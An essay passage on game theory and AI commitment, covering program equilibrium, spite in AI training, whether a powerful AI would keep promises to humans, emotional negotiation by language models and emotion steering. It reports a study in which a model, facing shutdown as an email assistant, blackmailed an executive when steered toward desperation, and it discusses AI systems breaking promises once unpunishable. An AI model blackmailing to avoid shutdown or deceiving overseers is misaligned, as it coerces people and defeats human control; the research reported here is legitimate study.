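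Others can predict more from a published policy than from a promise about one deal. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine policies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player could split a sum equally or keep it all. A language model read both players' policies and applied the choosing player's policy. The highest-scoring policy shared with exactly those that would share with it. The policy of always keeping everything came last, because only the unconditionally generous policy shared with it.

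That ranking depends on how Glass scored the game. He assumed that extra money matters less to someone who already has some, so receiving half of the sum raised a player's score about five times as much as giving half away lowered it. If he had scored the game in plain money, the selfish policy would have come third out of nine. The tournament also held every player to its published policy, whereas a company could publish one policy and run another.

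### Programs that read each other

Programs can avoid that problem if each reads the code that the other will actually run. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs that receive each other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

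| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3 | You get 0 |
| You defect | You get 5 | You get 1 |

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

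This arrangement is fragile because it compares the programs' text instead of their behaviour. If two companies write the same rule and one adds a blank line, both programs defect and each company gets 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A better program would respond to what the other program does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one called FairBot in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another companion piece to their book. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Their institute proved that two FairBots cooperate even if written in different programming languages. But Glass notes that these proofs have worked only for agents written in a specially built logical language. In a 2013 tournament between ordinary programs, attempts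 to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Programs could also simulate each other, but each simulation would then contain another, without end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in which each program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that choice, so two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

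Language models may make reading code more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 strategies would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, even without the programs' names and comments. If players read each other that accurately and cooperated with whatever looked cooperative, they would average about 2.9 points, while a player that always defected would get about 1.5. Cooperators would stay ahead as long as accuracy was above about 63 percent.

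Those 239 strategies weren't written to mislead a reader, though. In a later experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to use deception in their programs. These agents tried feints but didn't do much better than their opponents. All of these programs were also short and readable, whereas a language model's own decisions come from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a program.

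### Simulated guilt and revenge

The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han, with several co-authors, have simulated the strategic side of emotions in agents that feel nothing. In one model, agents agree to cooperate over many rounds but sometimes defect by mistake. The strategies that spread were those in which agents took revenge when an agreement broke down. Letting agents apologise and forgive raised cooperation further, provided that the apologising agent gave up enough for the apology to be sincere.

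Forgiveness helps cooperation survive mistakes. If two agents each defect by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, and both punish the first defection forever, their cooperation has only about a 13 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

In their model of guilt, an agent counts its own offences and pays a penalty once the count reaches a threshold. Agents that always paid lost out to agents without guilt. Cooperation could thrive when an agent paid only if a partner who had also defected paid too. This matches Hirshleifer's distinction between affections and passions, since guilt helped only when it depended on the partner's behaviour. Because "guilt" here is a count and a penalty, the simulations show that a rule can serve the strategic function of an emotion, but not that human guilt evolved for that purpose.

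### The case against building in spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues against giving AI systems a taste for revenge, which a designer might want to do if revenge can support cooperation. The organisation, which studies catastrophic conflict involving AI, defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. That includes vengefulness, but not punishing someone purely to change their behaviour.

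It describes four ways that training could produce spite and suggests changes that might prevent it:

| How spite could arise | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| As a commitment device | Opponents give way to an agent that will accept large losses in a fight | Remove games like chicken from training |
| As a direct route to a high score | Training keeps whichever agent beats the others, so harming them helps | Select agents on absolute performance |
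| By learning from people | An agent copies someone who retaliates even when it does no good | Filter the examples, or instruct the people who provide them |
| By accident | A useful habit of punishing carries over to cases where it is useless | Search for situations that provoke spite, and penalise it |

Training may also fail to limit how harsh the punishments are. If a terrible threat makes every agent behave, no agent ever carries it out, so training never penalizes its severity.

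Spite can turn a dispute that two agents would have settled into a fight. Suppose two AI systems are disputing who gets $100 million. A fight would destroy $40 million, and the winner would get the remaining $60 million. Each system is a little overconfident and puts its own chance of winning at 65 percent, so it expects to get $39 million from fighting and expects its opponent to get $21 million. If they care only about money, both prefer an even split.

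Now suppose each system counts every dollar its opponent gets as a 50-cent loss of its own. An even split is then worth 50 − 25 = 25 to each system, and a fight is worth 39 − 10.5 = 28.5, so both fight. If they are equally strong, each ends up with $30 million on average instead of $50 million. The same spite would gain a system money against an opponent that cares only about money, because that opponent would have to offer it more than $52 million to avoid a fight. But two spiteful systems would each insist on more than $52 million, and no division can give both that much.

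A system without spite might get worse offers. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this risk but expects it to be small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful a system is. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim in the first row of the table, because hidden spite can't work as a commitment device. The organisation still wants AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and says researchers need better tests to tell this apart from spite. It is also unsure whether developers could reliably reduce spite in a system whose training had otherwise gone wrong.

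### Whether an AI would keep a promise

Promises raise the same problem of what others can check. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people who could still shut down a young AI system but let it become far more capable than any human in return for its promise to spend part of what it gains on humanity's future.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the system would break the promise. They argue that people have a sense of honour because a good reputation brings benefits in the distant future, and because evolution could more easily make people dislike cheating in general than make them keep only the promises that would benefit them. They doubt that AI training would produce the same general dislike of cheating. And once the system was powerful enough, nobody could punish it for cheating.

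They allow that an AI system might be able to bind itself, but argue that people couldn't tell whether it had. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if more than 80 percent of the cars on offer work. If sellers can recognise such a buyer, they will offer the broken cars.

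The opposing case, which doesn't rely on human honour, involves a hypothetical AI system that never lies and can reliably turn itself into one that will do a particular thing. People offer to free it in return for half of what it gains. Because it won't lie, it can only give a truthful yes or a truthful no. It prefers the deal to nothing, so it binds itself to share and says yes. It might also have reason to be honest with people who can't read its mind, because they will then make it more offers.

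This argument avoids the toxin puzzle by assuming that the system can bind itself. But a kidnapper could extract a binding promise in the same way, so the system would have to decide in advance which kinds of offer it will honour. Another objection is that AI systems might be honest with their equals, who can check on them, but not with weaker humans.

The argument shows that an honourable AI system is possible and could benefit from its honour, but only if people could distinguish it from a system that merely claimed to be honourable. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet do this for a system much more capable than people. The prospects are better for weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these may keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable people, and instructions sharply reduced cheating in the catering experiment. But they don't think a weaker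 system's promise would bind a more capable successor, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

### Language models that act angry

In 2011, Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch found that people conceded more to a computer character that looked angry than to one that looked happy. More recent experiments test how the machine behaves, rather than how people respond to it.

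In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over 350 real products, with instructions to act angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, or with no assigned emotion. In half the runs, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal was possible. Happy buyers reached a deal 28.9 percent of the time, buyers with no assigned emotion 15.3 percent and angry buyers 0.4 percent.

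Sellers lowered their prices faster for angry buyers than for any others, but the angry buyers still walked away from 87 percent of negotiations. A person's temper is useful in bargaining only if the other side can make an offer that the person will accept, and these buyers refused almost everything. Fearful buyers won bigger discounts than happy ones, 17.4 percent compared with 10.1 percent, but they closed so few deals that they saved only about 0.6 percent of the retail price per negotiation. Happy buyers saved 2.9 percent.

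The instructions for anger included resisting "aggressive discount requests", which suits a seller better than a buyer. But the results were similar when the models received only the name of the emotion. All five were also well behind the best models available by 2026, so newer ones might play an angry buyer more skilfully.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped agents claim a larger share of the deals they made but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. A warm manner may help agents reach an agreement, but it doesn't show that they will keep to it.

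Some models punish unfairness without any instruction to be angry. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed models and people how someone had divided 30 points with another person. Each observer had 10 points and could give up some of them, as many as 9 depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The models punished more often than people did. They punished much more at a 16–14 split than at 15–15, and the number of points they had to give up generally affected them less than it affected people. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more.

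A model that punishes others no matter how many points it must give up acts as if it were committed to retaliating. But the game was anonymous and lasted one round, so nobody could have foreseen the punishment and been deterred by it. A model also has nothing to spend its points on, which may be why it gives them up so easily.

### Emotion-like representations inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly, without telling it to act out an emotion. In a method called steering, they find a pattern of activity associated with text about anger, for example, and add it while the model is running.

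*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering models towards sadness or disgust made most of them reject more unfair offers in ultimatum games, as those emotions do in people. The paper suggests that this may be because the human results are described in the models' training data. If so, imitation would be enough to explain the refusals. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Lin, Du and colleagues steered small models in seven kinds of strategic game. The models' choices shifted, but often in unstable ways that didn't match what people do.

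In the most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found internal patterns for 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72 percent of runs when the researchers steered it towards desperation, and in none when they steered it towards calm.

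Anger had a less regular effect. Steering the model slightly toward anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly reduced blackmail, because the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair regardless of what its target did. This gave up the model's only leverage, since the target has no reason to comply once the secret is out.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything. They found that the patterns track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. They found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own mood, though the model can keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the patterns change what the model writes without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in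 animals. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to reflect that agent's history and circumstances, not only the emotion concepts it learned from human writing.

None of these experiments shows a language model using an emotion to commit itself. The steering results show more than imitation of tone, because an internal pattern can cause a model to make a choice that leaves it worse off. But commitment also requires another party to foresee that choice and offer better terms because of it. The experiment by Luca and colleagues came closest, since sellers made concessions to angry buyers, but those buyers were following instructions and gained almost nothing. The sad models provide no evidence for Hagen's claim that depression works as a strike, because they had no continuing work or care to withhold.

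A better test would steer some responders towards anger and let proposers talk to them before making offers. If proposers offered more to the steered responders, and those responders still refused low offers after hearing good arguments for taking the money, the anger would be working as a commitment. The result might not apply to an ordinary model, because the steered responders couldn't switch off the steering. The researchers would have supplied the commitment, as the drug did for the man in Parfit's robbery.
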